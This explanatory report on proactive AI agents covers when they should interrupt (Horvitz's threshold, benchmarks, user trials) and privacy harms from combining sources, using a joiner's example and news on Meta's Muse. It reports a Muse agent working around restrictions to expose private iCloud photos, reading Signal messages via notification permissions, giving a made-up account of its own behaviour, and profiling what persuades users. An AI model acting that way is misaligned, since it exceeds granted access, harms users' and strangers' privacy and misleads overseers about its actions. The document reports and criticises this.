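Preparing ahead can also make an assistant less useful. In a scenario about prioritizing museum conservation work, the reactive assistant covered all 14 of the user's needs, while ProAct covered seven. ProAct anticipated some needs correctly, but the material it added to the conversation crowded out more important answers. It was also slightly slower on average than the reactive assistant in the scenarios about negotiation, construction sites and school transport.

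The example that Hu and colleagues highlight is weaker evidence for ProAct than their averages. In a conversation about savings and pensions, ProAct finished in six turns instead of nine, partly, they say, because its first reply answered two later questions in advance. But ProAct's predictor needs at least one earlier exchange, so it had not yet run, and this was an ordinary reply that happened to cover more than was asked. Over 200 scenarios, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average reduction was about 1.0 to 1.5 turns.

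All of this took place in a closed world, where a fact sheet held every relevant fact and the designers had made many of the needs predictable. The joiner's price rise came from outside, and nothing in her earlier conversations suggested it was coming. ProAct is good evidence that an agent should predict needs before it prepares for them, but weaker evidence on whether an agent can predict them well from a real person's mail.

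### Coco: watching the screen and learning from reactions

Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Deep Personalization* that two people in the same situation may want different amounts of help. Their desktop agent, Coco, learns each user's preferences by watching the screen and noting how the user reacts to its offers.

A fairly small model, called the observer, runs on the user's computer. The software discards screenshots that barely differ from the previous one and sends the rest to the observer, along with mouse and keyboard actions. For each stretch of activity, the observer writes a short description of what has happened, a guess at what the user is trying to do, a reason for or against offering help, and a yes or no, which is called the wake decision. The whole step took 2.8 seconds on average on an RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers.

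The descriptions go into a memory that also holds more general statements about the user, each linked to the observations that support it. Before the observer next decides whether to offer help, it receives its most recent descriptions and the general statements most relevant to the current activity. If it decides to offer help, a second, more capable model prepares that help and can search the memory for more information. This second model runs in the cloud, so some of the user's information may leave the computer even though the raw screenshots do not.

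Unlike an agent that searches a mailbox, Coco sees its sources as they pass by on the screen and has to remember them. In one of the researchers' test cases, a user is about to assign reviewers to six conference papers. The rules, which the user read earlier in a team chat, call for three reviewers per paper and at most five papers per reviewer. Emails show that only four people have accepted, and that one of them will take no more than three papers and has a conflict of interest with one paper. The website lists the papers. The six papers need 18 reviews, which is exactly as many as the four reviewers can do, so if one more person refused, there would be too few reviews. This conclusion isn't written in the chat, the emails or the website.

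Coco adjusts the observer using the user's reactions. It counts the decision to make an offer as right if the user accepts the offer and wrong if the user rejects it. From these reactions alone, the observer might learn to avoid mistakes by staying silent, so Coco also searches the record for missed chances to help, such as moments when the user repeated the same operation many times, got stuck, or turned to another AI tool. It uses these examples to rewrite the observer's instructions or to train a small add-on to the model.

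Coco first shows an offer as a small pop-up that disappears after a while. If the user doesn't click on it, Coco counts the offer as unwanted, even if the user was away from the computer.

Shao and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 108 computer tasks. A language model labelled each moment according to whether one of four fictional users would want help, and people checked the moments labelled yes. The researchers measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of wanted moments an agent catches with the share of its offers that are wanted. With Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, F1 rose from 0.19 without any learning to 0.48 when Coco rewrote the observer's instructions. The model scored lower, at 0.39, when it was instead given the exact user description used to produce the labels.

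The gain is less impressive than it looks because the untrained observer hardly ever offered help. Based on the test's label counts, an agent that offered help at every moment would have reached an F1 of about 0.44. Coco was far more selective, but it still offered help at 25 per cent of the moments when the user wanted none, up from 5 per cent before training. Nearly all of the improvement came from two fictional users who like to delegate work. F1 did not improve for a user who prefers to learn by doing and wanted help at only 10 of 285 test moments, which suggests that this kind of learning is least useful to people who rarely want help.

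Ten people then used Coco in their daily work for a week. The researchers counted a thumbs-up as a success, a dismissal as a false alarm, and a request made while Coco was silent as a missed chance. The resulting score rose from 0.20 to 0.52. On the first day, six of the ten got no suggestion that they found helpful, and all six did later. The study had no comparison group, so part of the rise may reflect people getting used to the tool. The score also doesn't count times when users wanted help but didn't ask for it.

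The rules Coco learned on one researcher's computer are perhaps more informative, and few people could have set them in advance on a settings page. By the second day, it had learned that the word "TODO" in a document often signals a chance to help. By the fifth, it offered help only when the user was filling in a TODO, not when the user was scrolling past it. By the seventh, it could distinguish writing something new, where the user welcomed help, from inserting checked material, which the user preferred to do alone.

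### PASK: detecting a need while people talk

The joiner's agent had all night, but an agent that follows a meeting or a lecture has only a second or two before the conversation moves on, which leaves little time to search memory. *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the wake decision a three-way choice. For each new piece of transcribed speech, its model, IntentFlow, can stay silent, help at once using only the recent conversation, or search long-term memory first.

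The quick option suits simple needs, such as explaining a term someone has just used. With the slower one, PASK summarises the recent conversation, picks out names and other key items, and uses them to search its memory. A smaller model then cuts the results down to the relevant facts. IntentFlow may still withhold a suggestion at that point, based on user context that was missing from the first decision.

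Its memory has three layers, arranged by how quickly the system needs them. A short profile of the user is always in the context window. A working layer keeps track of the current session. Everything older goes into a large store, organised as a tree of topics, and the system searches only the branch that fits the current subject. It updates the profile after a session ends to avoid slowing down a live conversation. Old preferences gradually lose weight, strong new evidence can replace them, and a single odd remark has little effect. If the joiner spent one evening comparing holiday flights, the system should not start treating her as a frequent traveller.

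The researchers trained IntentFlow on 100,000 synthetic examples and then on 2,000 real sessions. They tested it on 100 further sessions with almost 4,000 turns of speech, about 42 per cent of which called for help. The main score was the average of a model's accuracy on turns that called for help and its accuracy on turns that called for silence. IntentFlow scored 84.2 per cent, compared with 80.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the general models tested, and 58.9 per cent for the open model from which the researchers had built IntentFlow. Several models did well on only one of the two kinds of turn. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was right on 93 per cent of the turns that called for silence but only 39 per cent of those that called for help.

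IntentFlow's advantage grew as conversations went on. After about half an hour, Gemini 3 Flash's score had fallen from 85.6 to 70.8 per cent, while IntentFlow's had fallen from 86.1 to 81.8. IntentFlow took around 1.4 seconds per turn, and only the model it was built from was faster.

IntentFlow had some advantage in these comparisons. The researchers drew its training and test sessions from the same collection, whereas the other models had only a written instruction. Most of the other models were also built for speed and low cost, and newer ones now perform better. Xie and colleagues credit the memory with keeping performance steady in long conversations, but IntentFlow had both special training and the memory, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. They offer case studies as evidence for the benefits of long-term memory.

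People who tried PASK gave it lukewarm ratings, with averages between 3 and 4 across three groups of 20, one for each setting. Help with learning rated highest, followed by help at work and then help with everyday life, which got many ratings of 2 or 3 and a few of 1. An assistant can often guess what someone at a lecture will need next, because a lecture has a subject and an order. It has far fewer clues on a day that mixes invoices, a dentist's appointment and a dinner party, which is the kind of day companies now sell proactive agents for.

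## How well does an agent judge when to speak?

An agent can speak too often and waste the user's attention, or stay silent too often and let her miss deadlines she hoped it would catch. In the 1990s, researchers worked out how to weigh these two mistakes against each other. Later tests suggest that language models catch most of the moments when people want help, but also speak up at many moments when people don't.

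### The interruption threshold

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), treats the choice as a gamble on what the user wants. The software estimates the probability, p, that the user wants help. If it speaks and the user does want help, the user gains a benefit, B. If it speaks and the user doesn't, the interruption has a cost, C. Speaking is worthwhile when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

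p × B > (1 − p) × C

p > C / (C + B)

Horvitz assigns a value to each of the four cases in which the agent speaks or stays silent and the user does or doesn't want help. B is the value of speaking minus the value of silence when the user wants help, and C is the value of silence minus the value of speaking when the user doesn't.

Suppose a useful suggestion gains the joiner 10 points and a useless one loses her 4. The agent should then speak whenever it estimates the chance that a suggestion is useful at more than 4/14, or about 29 per cent. More than half of its suggestions can be useless and still leave her better off overall, because a useful one helps her more than a useless one annoys her.

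The threshold also depends on what she is doing. If she is halfway through a difficult cut, an interruption might lose her 20 points, which raises the threshold to 0.667. If a deadline is an hour away, a useful suggestion might be worth 30 points, and with the usual loss of 4 the threshold falls to 0.118. Horvitz similarly says that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task.

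The agent can also ask a question first. A question usually annoys people less than unwanted help, but it is less useful than help they want. Suppose a short question gains the joiner 6 points when she wants help and loses her 1 when she doesn't. The agent should then stay silent if the probability that she wants help is below 0.143, ask if it is between 0.143 and 0.429, and make the full suggestion if it is higher.

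Horvitz applied these ideas in LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It used this estimate to decide whether to do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar with a draft appointment. Users could set both thresholds. Horvitz recorded when people turned to the calendar on their own and found that they wanted to read the message first and took longer over longer messages, up to a limit. LookOut therefore waited before offering help.

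### Why rare events are hard

Most of what arrives in a mailbox deserves no suggestion, so even a fairly accurate detector is annoying. Suppose 200 items reach the joiner's agent each day and four of them deserve a suggestion. Its detector catches 90 per cent of those four and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 196. On an average day, that gives her 3.6 good suggestions and 9.8 bad ones. The detector's precision, the share of its suggestions that she wants, is 0.27, just below the threshold of 0.286. If the agent speaks at every flag, she gains 36 points from the good suggestions and loses 39.2 from the bad ones, so she would be slightly better off without it.

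Small changes in the detector have very different effects:

| Wanted items caught | Other items wrongly flagged | Good suggestions a day | Bad suggestions a day | Precision | Net points a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% | −3.2 |
| 100% | 5% | 4.0 | 9.8 | 29% | +0.8 |
| 90% | 2% | 3.6 | 3.9 | 48% | +20.3 |
| 70% | 1% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 59% | +20.2 |

Even if the agent catches every wanted item, the joiner barely breaks even. Cutting wrong flags from 5 to 2 per cent helps far more, and a cautious detector that misses nearly a third of the wanted items does about as well as that cut. The agent could achieve some of this improvement by reading the relevant contract before speaking.

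### The Proactive Agent benchmark

In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) created a test that later researchers have often built on. They recorded people's computer activity, such as typing and web browsing, and drew 233 test events from coding, writing and daily life. At each event, a language model could propose a task or stay silent. A separate model then judged whether the user would have accepted that choice. The researchers had trained this judge on verdicts from three people per proposal, and it scored an F1 of 0.92 against the majority verdict.

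The best model was a version of Qwen2-7B, a small open model, trained on 6,790 generated events. It caught every need, but people would have wanted only half of its proposals, so its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.66. GPT-4o did nearly as well without special training, but people would have wanted just 35 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's proposals.

Most of the models offered help too often. They did so when the user had merely switched between programs, or before the user's aim was clear, which made their proposals vague. Claude 3 Sonnet offered help too rarely, detecting only 27 per cent of the cases where the user needed it.

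When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the judge's feedback on a draft answer, the model became more cautious. Its precision rose from 48 to 55 per cent, but its recall fell from 98 to 57 per cent. Letting it propose up to three tasks at once raised precision to 64 per cent without this drop in recall. However, the judge counted a set as a success if the user would accept any task in it, and a real user would have to read them all.

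Staying silent was acceptable for only about half of the test events, compared with 98 per cent of the items in the joiner's mailbox. An agent that speaks almost every time can therefore do fairly well on this benchmark and still interrupt far too often in daily use.

### Does the wake decision need a large model?

Asking a language model about every event takes time and computing power, even when the answer is to stay silent. A desktop demonstration of Lu and colleagues' agent queries the model every 15 seconds. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller model, TGL, on the same benchmark.

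TGL works on a graph, a network that links each event to the files, programs and web pages involved, and to the events just before and after it. If a user keeps returning to one file, the graph connects all those visits. TGL uses these links to estimate the probability that the current event warrants help, and to rank the linked items by relevance. When the probability reaches 0.5, the software sends the user's recent activity and up to 20 of the ranked items to a language model, which writes the suggestion.

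TGL takes 14 milliseconds per event on a laptop. Qwen3-8B, an open language model that the researchers trained to answer yes or no, takes 1.2 seconds on the same machine. TGL is also better at telling when help is needed. Given one event that requires help and one that doesn't, it assigns the higher probability to the one that requires help about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best language model in this comparison and 50 per cent for guessing. However, the language models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

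Liu and colleagues then combined TGL with 14 language models, including much larger ones. F1 rose for all of them, by 0.17 on average but by only 0.03 for GPT-5.4. Better timing explains little of this improvement. When the researchers removed TGL's wake decision and had the language models respond to every event, average F1 fell by 0.03. Replacing TGL's ranked items with random ones reduced it by 0.09. On this benchmark, where speaking is so often right, choosing what to talk about seems to matter more than choosing when to speak.

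TGL's estimates are also hard to use with Horvitz's rule, which requires accurate probabilities. In the main comparison, the estimates differed from the observed frequencies by about 33 percentage points on average. Liu and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 throughout, regardless of how much an interruption would disrupt the user.

*Perceive Before Reasoning* (Ding, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for phones that also puts a small model in front of a larger one. The small model filters out most of the moments that call for silence, and the larger model can still decide against a suggestion. Compared with an earlier system, this one reduced the rate of false triggers from 13.8 to 7.2 per cent, raised the success rate from 21 to 41 per cent and cut the expected computing by 69 per cent. The researchers also trained the larger model for the task, so the filter may not account for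 all of the improvement. If the 7.2 per cent rate applied to the joiner's 196 unimportant items, she would still get about 14 unwanted suggestions a day.

A small model therefore looks good enough for a quick first check, but it could easily miss a case like the joiner's software renewal, which was urgent only because of the contract.

### Tests with simulated users

The events in Lu and colleagues' test are fixed, so a suggestion cannot change what the user does next. *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, or PARE, instead uses a language model to play the user of a simulated phone. The simulated user has to move through the apps screen by screen, while the assistant can look up information in any app directly. The assistant has read-only tools until the user accepts a proposal, and then it gets the tools to carry it out.

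The researchers ran seven models through 143 tasks, four times each. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Tasks completed, on average | Tasks completed in all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% |

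Claude 4.5 Sonnet made proposals less than half as often as GPT-5 and completed more tasks. All four models have since been succeeded, so the completion rates are out of date, but the low figures in the last column also point to inconsistency between runs, which the average score doesn't show. An agent that catches a deadline on one run may miss the same deadline on the next, and its user cannot tell which will happen.

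Bad timing was a more common problem than unwanted content. For all seven models, the simulated user put proposals aside to look for more information more often than it rejected them outright. It put aside 18 per cent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals and 75 per cent of Gemma's. Typically, the assistant has the full text of a new email and proposes a meeting when the user has seen only a shortened notification. The user then opens the email instead of answering. LookOut's users also wanted to read a message before getting help with it.

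People differ in how often they want suggestions, and *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant can learn this from feedback. The study simulated 32 people at home, with different personalities and routines. Every 2.5 minutes, the assistant either made a recommendation or stayed silent. A language model playing the resident then gave the assistant up to four points, one each for content, frequency, timing and manner. The researchers based these criteria on a survey of 353 people. At the end of each day, the assistant trained on the ratings.

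The agent's average score rose from 2.2 to about 3.3 over 14 simulated days. It began by making 24 recommendations an hour, speaking at every opportunity, and later made about six. The share of its recommendations that scored at least three points rose from 51 to 72 per cent. Explicit ratings were essential to this improvement, since a version that remembered its past recommendations but not their ratings did little better than one with no memory.

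Six recommendations an hour would still add up to almost a hundred in a 16-hour day. The assistant also did much worse with some residents than with others. It scored only about 2.5 with a resident who wanted analytical suggestions between six and nine in the morning and more reflective ones after nine at night.

*π-BENCH* (2026) measures a different kind of initiative. Most of its 100 tasks begin with a short request from a simulated professional, such as a pharmacist or a law trainee, who leaves important needs unstated. Its proactivity score is the share of these needs that the agent meets or asks about before the user spells them out. A separate completeness score measures how fully the agent does the work. GPT-5.4 had the best proactivity score, 67.0 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 the best completeness score, 67.6 per cent.

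An agent can score well on completeness and badly on proactivity. When preparing a legal matter for someone else to take over, agents met 84 per cent of the requirements on average but anticipated only 38 per cent of the unstated needs. They could usually draft the document, but often left the user to point out missing materials or follow-up work. Removing related earlier sessions with the user lowered proactivity by an average of 9.5 points across three models, but completeness by only 2.5. *π-BENCH* doesn't deduct points for unnecessary questions, however, so a high score doesn't prove that an agent can judge when to keep quiet.

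### What simulated users cannot show

Simulation results depend heavily on which model plays the user. The PARE researchers usually used GPT-5-mini. When they used Claude 4.5 Sonnet instead, on a set of 50 tasks, the acceptance rate for GPT-5's proposals fell from 71 to 35 per cent. They report that the ranking of the assistants stayed the same, but their figures only partly support this. As an assistant, Claude 4.5 Sonnet always had the highest acceptance rate. In tasks completed, however, it beat Gemini 3 Flash by 10.5 points when GPT-5-mini played the user and trailed it by 8 points when Qwen 3 4B did.

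A simulated user also doesn't lose concentration when interrupted, so whoever designs the test decides how much harm an interruption does, which is one of the two numbers that Horvitz's rule needs. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* acknowledges that its simulated users don't get tired, have moods or multitask as real people do, and that they all trust an assistant equally. Some real people would accept a proposal without checking it, while others would reject a good one because it came at a bad moment.

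Kim and colleagues asked three graduate students to review their simulated residents' ratings, and the students found 91 per cent of the ratings reasonable. This suggests the ratings are plausible for the characters, but a real person living with the assistant might still find it exhausting. The simulation also lasted only fourteen days, so it cannot show whether someone would start ignoring the suggestions, or turn them off, after three months. These simulations are still useful for comparing designs under controlled conditions, and *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* reuses PARE, ProPerSim and a system based on TGL to test attacks on agents.

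### Trials with real people

The best evidence from real users comes from programming, where software can easily detect what a person is working on. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) recruited 65 students, who each spent 20 minutes coding with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions.

Two of the versions were cautious about timing. They made suggestions only after the student had been inactive for five seconds, and at most once every 20 seconds. If the student's program produced an error, they offered help at once, because the student had stopped to see the result. One of these two versions could also preview its changes in the student's code. The third version waited only five seconds between suggestions and showed five at a time instead of three.

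Students completed 12 to 18 per cent more tasks with the proactive assistants. The version that interrupted most also improved productivity, but the share of students who preferred it to the ordinary assistant was half the share who preferred the same assistant with cautious timing. A test that counted only completed tasks would not have shown this difference. In terms of Horvitz's rule, an interruption can have a real downside even if the person gets more done.

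Part of the productivity gain may have come from the proactive assistants' ability to read the students' code, rather than from their timing. With the ordinary assistant, students had to copy in their code or describe it. The students used each assistant for only 20 minutes, which is too short to show whether they would get used to the interruptions or grow tired of them.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed developers for five days and recorded 229 offers of help. Their reactions varied with the moment:

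| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Developer engaged | Developer dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer saved a finished set of changes | 155 | 52% | Not stated |
| After the developer wrote an unclear request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer declined an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Developers were most receptive when they had just finished something, and their engagement at these moments held steady over the five days. They were least receptive just after they had turned down the AI's work, when a second offer may have felt like nagging. Engaging with an offer doesn't mean it helped, and the estimates for the two smaller groups are imprecise. Still, the pattern fits the timing rules that Chen and colleagues chose, which also delayed offers until a pause in the work.

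Programmers often save their changes when they finish a piece of work, and software can easily detect this. The joiner's agent gets no such signal when she puts down a chisel. If it reads only her email and calendar, it has to guess whether she is free, and it may do better to hold anything that isn't urgent until a time she has chosen.

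## What privacy is lost when an agent combines sources?

A well-timed suggestion can still reduce the user's privacy. Suppose a hospital's hand clinic emails the joiner to confirm an appointment on Thursday 14 January, asking her to eat nothing after midnight and to bring somebody who can drive her home. Her calendar, otherwise full for the month, is blank for the two weeks after the appointment. A job schedule in her work files shows that she is due to fit a customer's staircase on 21 January. The next morning, her agent suggests moving the staircase job to 4 February because she will probably be recovering from an operation, and drafts a message to the customer.

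The suggestion is useful because she had overlooked the clash. But the draft explains the delay by mentioning an operation that she never told the agent about.

### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is the view that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed it in 2004 and developed it in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which the sender shares it. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss a test result with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

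The joiner's suggestion involves several flows:

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Type of information | Terms of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's email | The clinic | The joiner | The joiner | A medical appointment | In confidence, and she decides who else learns of it |
| The job details | The customer | The joiner | The customer | An address, and when someone will be at home | For fitting the staircase |
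| Background reading | The joiner's accounts | The agent, on a company's computers | The joiner and the customer | All of the above, and the gap in her calendar | The company's terms, which only the joiner accepted |
| The suggestion | The agent | The joiner | The joiner | A probable operation and a recovery period | For her alone |
| The draft, if she sends it | The joiner | The customer | The joiner | The operation, as an excuse | None, so the customer may repeat it |

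The joiner is free to tell her customer about the operation, and she chooses to do so if she reads the draft and sends it anyway. But if she approves it in a hurry because the new date looks right, the customer learns a medical fact that nobody decided to share.

Contextual integrity explains why the joiner might object even though she switched on the connectors for her mail, calendar and files. On a simpler view of privacy, where only consent matters, nothing has gone wrong. But she agreed to each source separately, and the sensitive fact appeared only when the agent combined them. With a reactive assistant, her own question would at least have determined which sources it combined, whereas here she learned of the combination from the result.

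Whether the company behind an agent counts as a new recipient of the user's information depends on its terms and on what it actually does with the data. If no person at the company reads her email, the agent can be seen as a tool, like the search box in her mailbox, that passes nothing to anyone new. This argument is fairly convincing while the software uses the email only to help her, but it weakens if the company trains models on what the agent has read, keeps a profile of her, or lets staff look at either.

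Established norms are also hard to apply to a product that is three months old. Nissenbaum favors existing norms by default, but accepts a new flow of information if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Reading the clinic's email to find a clash could pass that test, because it helps the joiner to rest her hand. Telling the customer about the operation doesn't help the joiner's treatment or the work on the staircase, and the message could have said only "I need to move the work to 4 February".

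An agent can collect too much, infer facts that nobody stated, disclose information in the wrong setting, or keep it for too long. A fix for one of these harms may not prevent the others. For example, deleting the agent's copy of the clinic's email after a week would not have stopped the draft from going to the customer on the first day.

### Broad collection

An agent cannot tell which messages matter until it has read them, so it has to collect far more than it uses. In the earlier example of a busy mailbox, it also read the 196 items a day that deserved no suggestion. The joiner would have no reason to think about the agent reading those items, because they produced no suggestions.

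An agent can also collect more data when it uses a permission for something its user did not have in mind. The best-documented case involves Muse and the messaging service Signal. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, although she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague looked into it and found that, on Android, the app's default settings let Muse see the phone's push notifications. Signal's end-to-end encryption means that only the devices of the people in a conversation can read the messages, but it cannot hide the text from software that has permission to read notifications on those devices.

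Reuters checked this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the effects of AI on society. On an Android phone, Muse read Signal messages through its notification permission. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. In both cases it bypassed Meta's own connector tool. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

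Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples in the investigation "isolated incidents" and told Reuters that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. People may have granted such a permission while setting up the app, but few would expect it to cover their Signal messages. Meta told reporters at the launch that users could limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period, Axios reported. Notification access is much broader because it can expose messages from any app that shows them in notifications.

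The tests confirm that Muse could read the messages. But the testers asked it to read them, while the employee received a reminder she had not asked for, so the tests don't show how often Muse reads messages unprompted.

### The dispute over a columnist's messages

A similar complaint had become public in September. Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., had been discussing the new iPhones with podcast co-host Stephen Robles. Moments later, Muse sent a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to prepare research. It also mentioned a message from Aten's editor about a column due on Monday. Aten had not asked for any of this and remembered refusing Muse access to the messages, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* (2026).

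Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, denied that this could happen without consent. He said Muse can read the contents of Apple's Messages app on a Mac only if the user has switched on both the Messages connector and Full Disk Access, a setting that lets an app read other apps' files. *Журналіст припустив, що Muse читає особисті повідомлення користувача без дозволу* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account based on TechCrunch's reporting, quotes his statement.

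The software developer Manton Reece tested part of that claim. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, describes adding test code to a Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside Apple's sandbox, the barrier that normally confines an app to its own files. The code tried two ways of reaching the messages, and Reuters later tested others:

| Route to the messages | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
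| Opening the Messages database on a Mac | Reece | macOS blocked it without Full Disk Access |
| Controlling another Mac app that has Full Disk Access | Reece | macOS asked the user for permission |
| Using accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac | Paul, with Signal and AI Now | Muse read Signal messages |
| Reading notifications on an Android phone | Paul, with Signal and AI Now | Muse read Signal messages |

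Reece concluded that Muse almost certainly does not read the Messages database without permission, and the first test supports this. But the Reuters tests, seven weeks later, found a route to messages on the Mac that does not involve the database. Muse could have seen Aten's conversation the same way, although nobody has shown that it did. There is still only one person's account of what Muse suggested and what Aten had agreed to. Apple changed its operating system in November in response to the complaint, giving people more control over how agents use their data.

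When Aten asked Muse how it knew about the conversation, it gave an explanation about reading notifications. Reece considers this a hallucination, the usual term for something a language model makes up. Users can expect such errors because a model asked to explain its own behaviour produces a plausible answer, and it may have no record of which tool supplied a piece of text. The joiner could not find out what her agent had read just by asking it, and would need a log written by the surrounding software.

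### Inference

In the joiner's case, none of the sources contains the word "operation". The agent inferred the operation from the fasting, the lift home and the blank fortnight. She might have been willing to let the agent read each detail without wanting it to draw that conclusion.

Language models are good at this kind of inference. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models could infer personal details such as location, income and age from the comments of 520 real Reddit users. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85 per cent of the time and within its top three guesses about 95 per cent of the time. In one example, somebody complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. This unusual traffic manoeuvre is associated with Melbourne, so the complaint reveals the city.

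The researchers had people label the correct answers by hand, so the test favours details that a careful human reader could also find. But the models did the work at about a hundredth of the cost, which matters more for privacy. Hardly anyone would pay an investigator to read a joiner's comments, but an agent can read her whole inbox overnight as part of a subscription. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a mailbox usually reveals more than a handful of public comments.

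Meta designed Muse to draw such conclusions. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed Muse's internal instructions, which direct it to infer a user's goals, including those the user has "not said out loud". Each night, Muse also analyses the day's conversations and notes which kinds of prompt work best on the user. One example note in the instructions is "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

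That example concerns how to influence someone, which is more sensitive than a shopping preference. A person who is easily persuaded late at night might not want anyone to know. Agents are also instructed to remove names and other identifying details from general lessons and pass them on to improve the product. Meta told the magazine that it uses these lessons to improve Muse as a whole and does not share them directly between individual users' machines.

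The evidence that the instructions exist is strong, because users can open the files in Muse's file browser and Meta did not dispute the findings. Meta replied that Muse remembers what matters to people so that it can be helpful. The instructions show what Meta wants Muse to do, but they are weaker evidence of what Muse has inferred about any particular person or how often its inferences are right.

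Mistaken inferences can also do harm. The clinic may only be examining the joiner's hand under sedation, and the blank fortnight may be a holiday. If the agent stores "recovering from hand surgery" in its memory, it may advise her to turn down work in February that she could do. She may never discover why, because the stored note will affect suggestions that don't mention it.

### Disclosure in the wrong setting

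An agent does limited damage if it doesn't reveal its conclusions. The risk grows when it writes to other people or displays something on a screen. Suppose the joiner has connected her laptop to a monitor to show the customer her drawings of the staircase. A notification appears that reads, "Move staircase? You'll be recovering from surgery." It was meant for the joiner, but the customer sitting beside her can read it too.

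A reactive assistant is less likely to cause this, since people tend to ask about their health when they are alone. A proactive agent chooses when to show a suggestion, and the previous section's measures of good timing don't cover who else can see the screen. The agent could reduce the risk by showing only "A January booking needs your attention" until she opens the message, although a vague notification is easier to ignore.

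An agent's drafts are easier to test for leaks. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used contextual integrity to build 493 cases in which an agent had to carry out a request with access to private information. In a typical case, the agent looks through a user's messages or notes and then writes to someone who should not learn everything in them. Even when told to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26 per cent of cases and Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, in about 39 per cent.

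The models did much better when asked directly whether a given disclosure was acceptable. An agent might therefore answer that a customer should not be told about the joiner's operation, and then mention it in the next draft, because the draft needs a convincing reason for the delay and the operation is the most convincing one available.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when an agent remembers a lot about its user. The researchers gave models invented profiles with more than 100 personal details each and a range of tasks, such as writing to different recipients. A detail that was essential for one task could be inappropriate in another. Some models wrongly revealed as many as 69 per cent of the details. GPT-5 wrongly revealed only 0.1 per cent on a single task, but 9.6 per cent over 40 tasks and 25.1 per cent when the researchers ran each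 prompt five times.

This growth matters for an agent that writes something every day. Suppose each draft has a 1 per cent chance of revealing something it shouldn't, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in *n* drafts is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. A joiner who sent five drafts a day without reading them closely might reasonably conclude after the first week that the agent could be trusted not to leak anything, but after 20 working days, or 100 drafts, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 per cent.

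In *CIMemories*, telling the models to be careful did not solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing. An agent that shares nothing is also of little use. For example, if the joiner writes to her insurer about lost income, the message should mention the operation.

Newer models have replaced all of those tested. Both benchmarks also start with an assigned task, so they measure how discreetly an agent writes but not how well it chooses which subjects to raise. A proactive agent can reveal too much in what it writes, and it can also raise a subject it shouldn't.

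### Reported disclosures in Muse

Meta employees who tested Muse before its public release had reported problems, according to internal posts that Paul described on the day of the launch. In the most serious case, someone asked an agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent worked around its restrictions and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. The request was harmless, but the agent apparently treated a privacy barrier as an obstacle to completing it. Other testers were delighted, including one who wrote that Muse had become "the third participant" on a honeymoon in Indonesia because it helped so much with the arrangements.

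Meta did not comment on the specific incidents. Vishal Shah, its vice-president of AI products, told Reuters that the company had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure, and that the extra work had brought it up to the minimum standard for release. He added that nobody could promise there would never be a mistake. Reuters saw the posts, but each describes one employee's experience with a version still under test.

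According to posts that Reuters described in November, Muse was chatting with an employee about tides and fishing weather when it added the exact balances of two bank accounts. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the figures belonged to somebody else. Colleagues received messages about childcare they had not requested and orders they had not placed. Another said that Muse had offered to contact a seller about a coffee table in what was "not my conversation" (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*).

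Muse may have been mixing up accounts and giving strangers details of other people's finances, which would mean that the isolation between users' machines had failed. It may instead have been inventing the messages, in which case it disclosed nobody's data. Roberts said many of the messages were hallucinations and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish which explanation was right.

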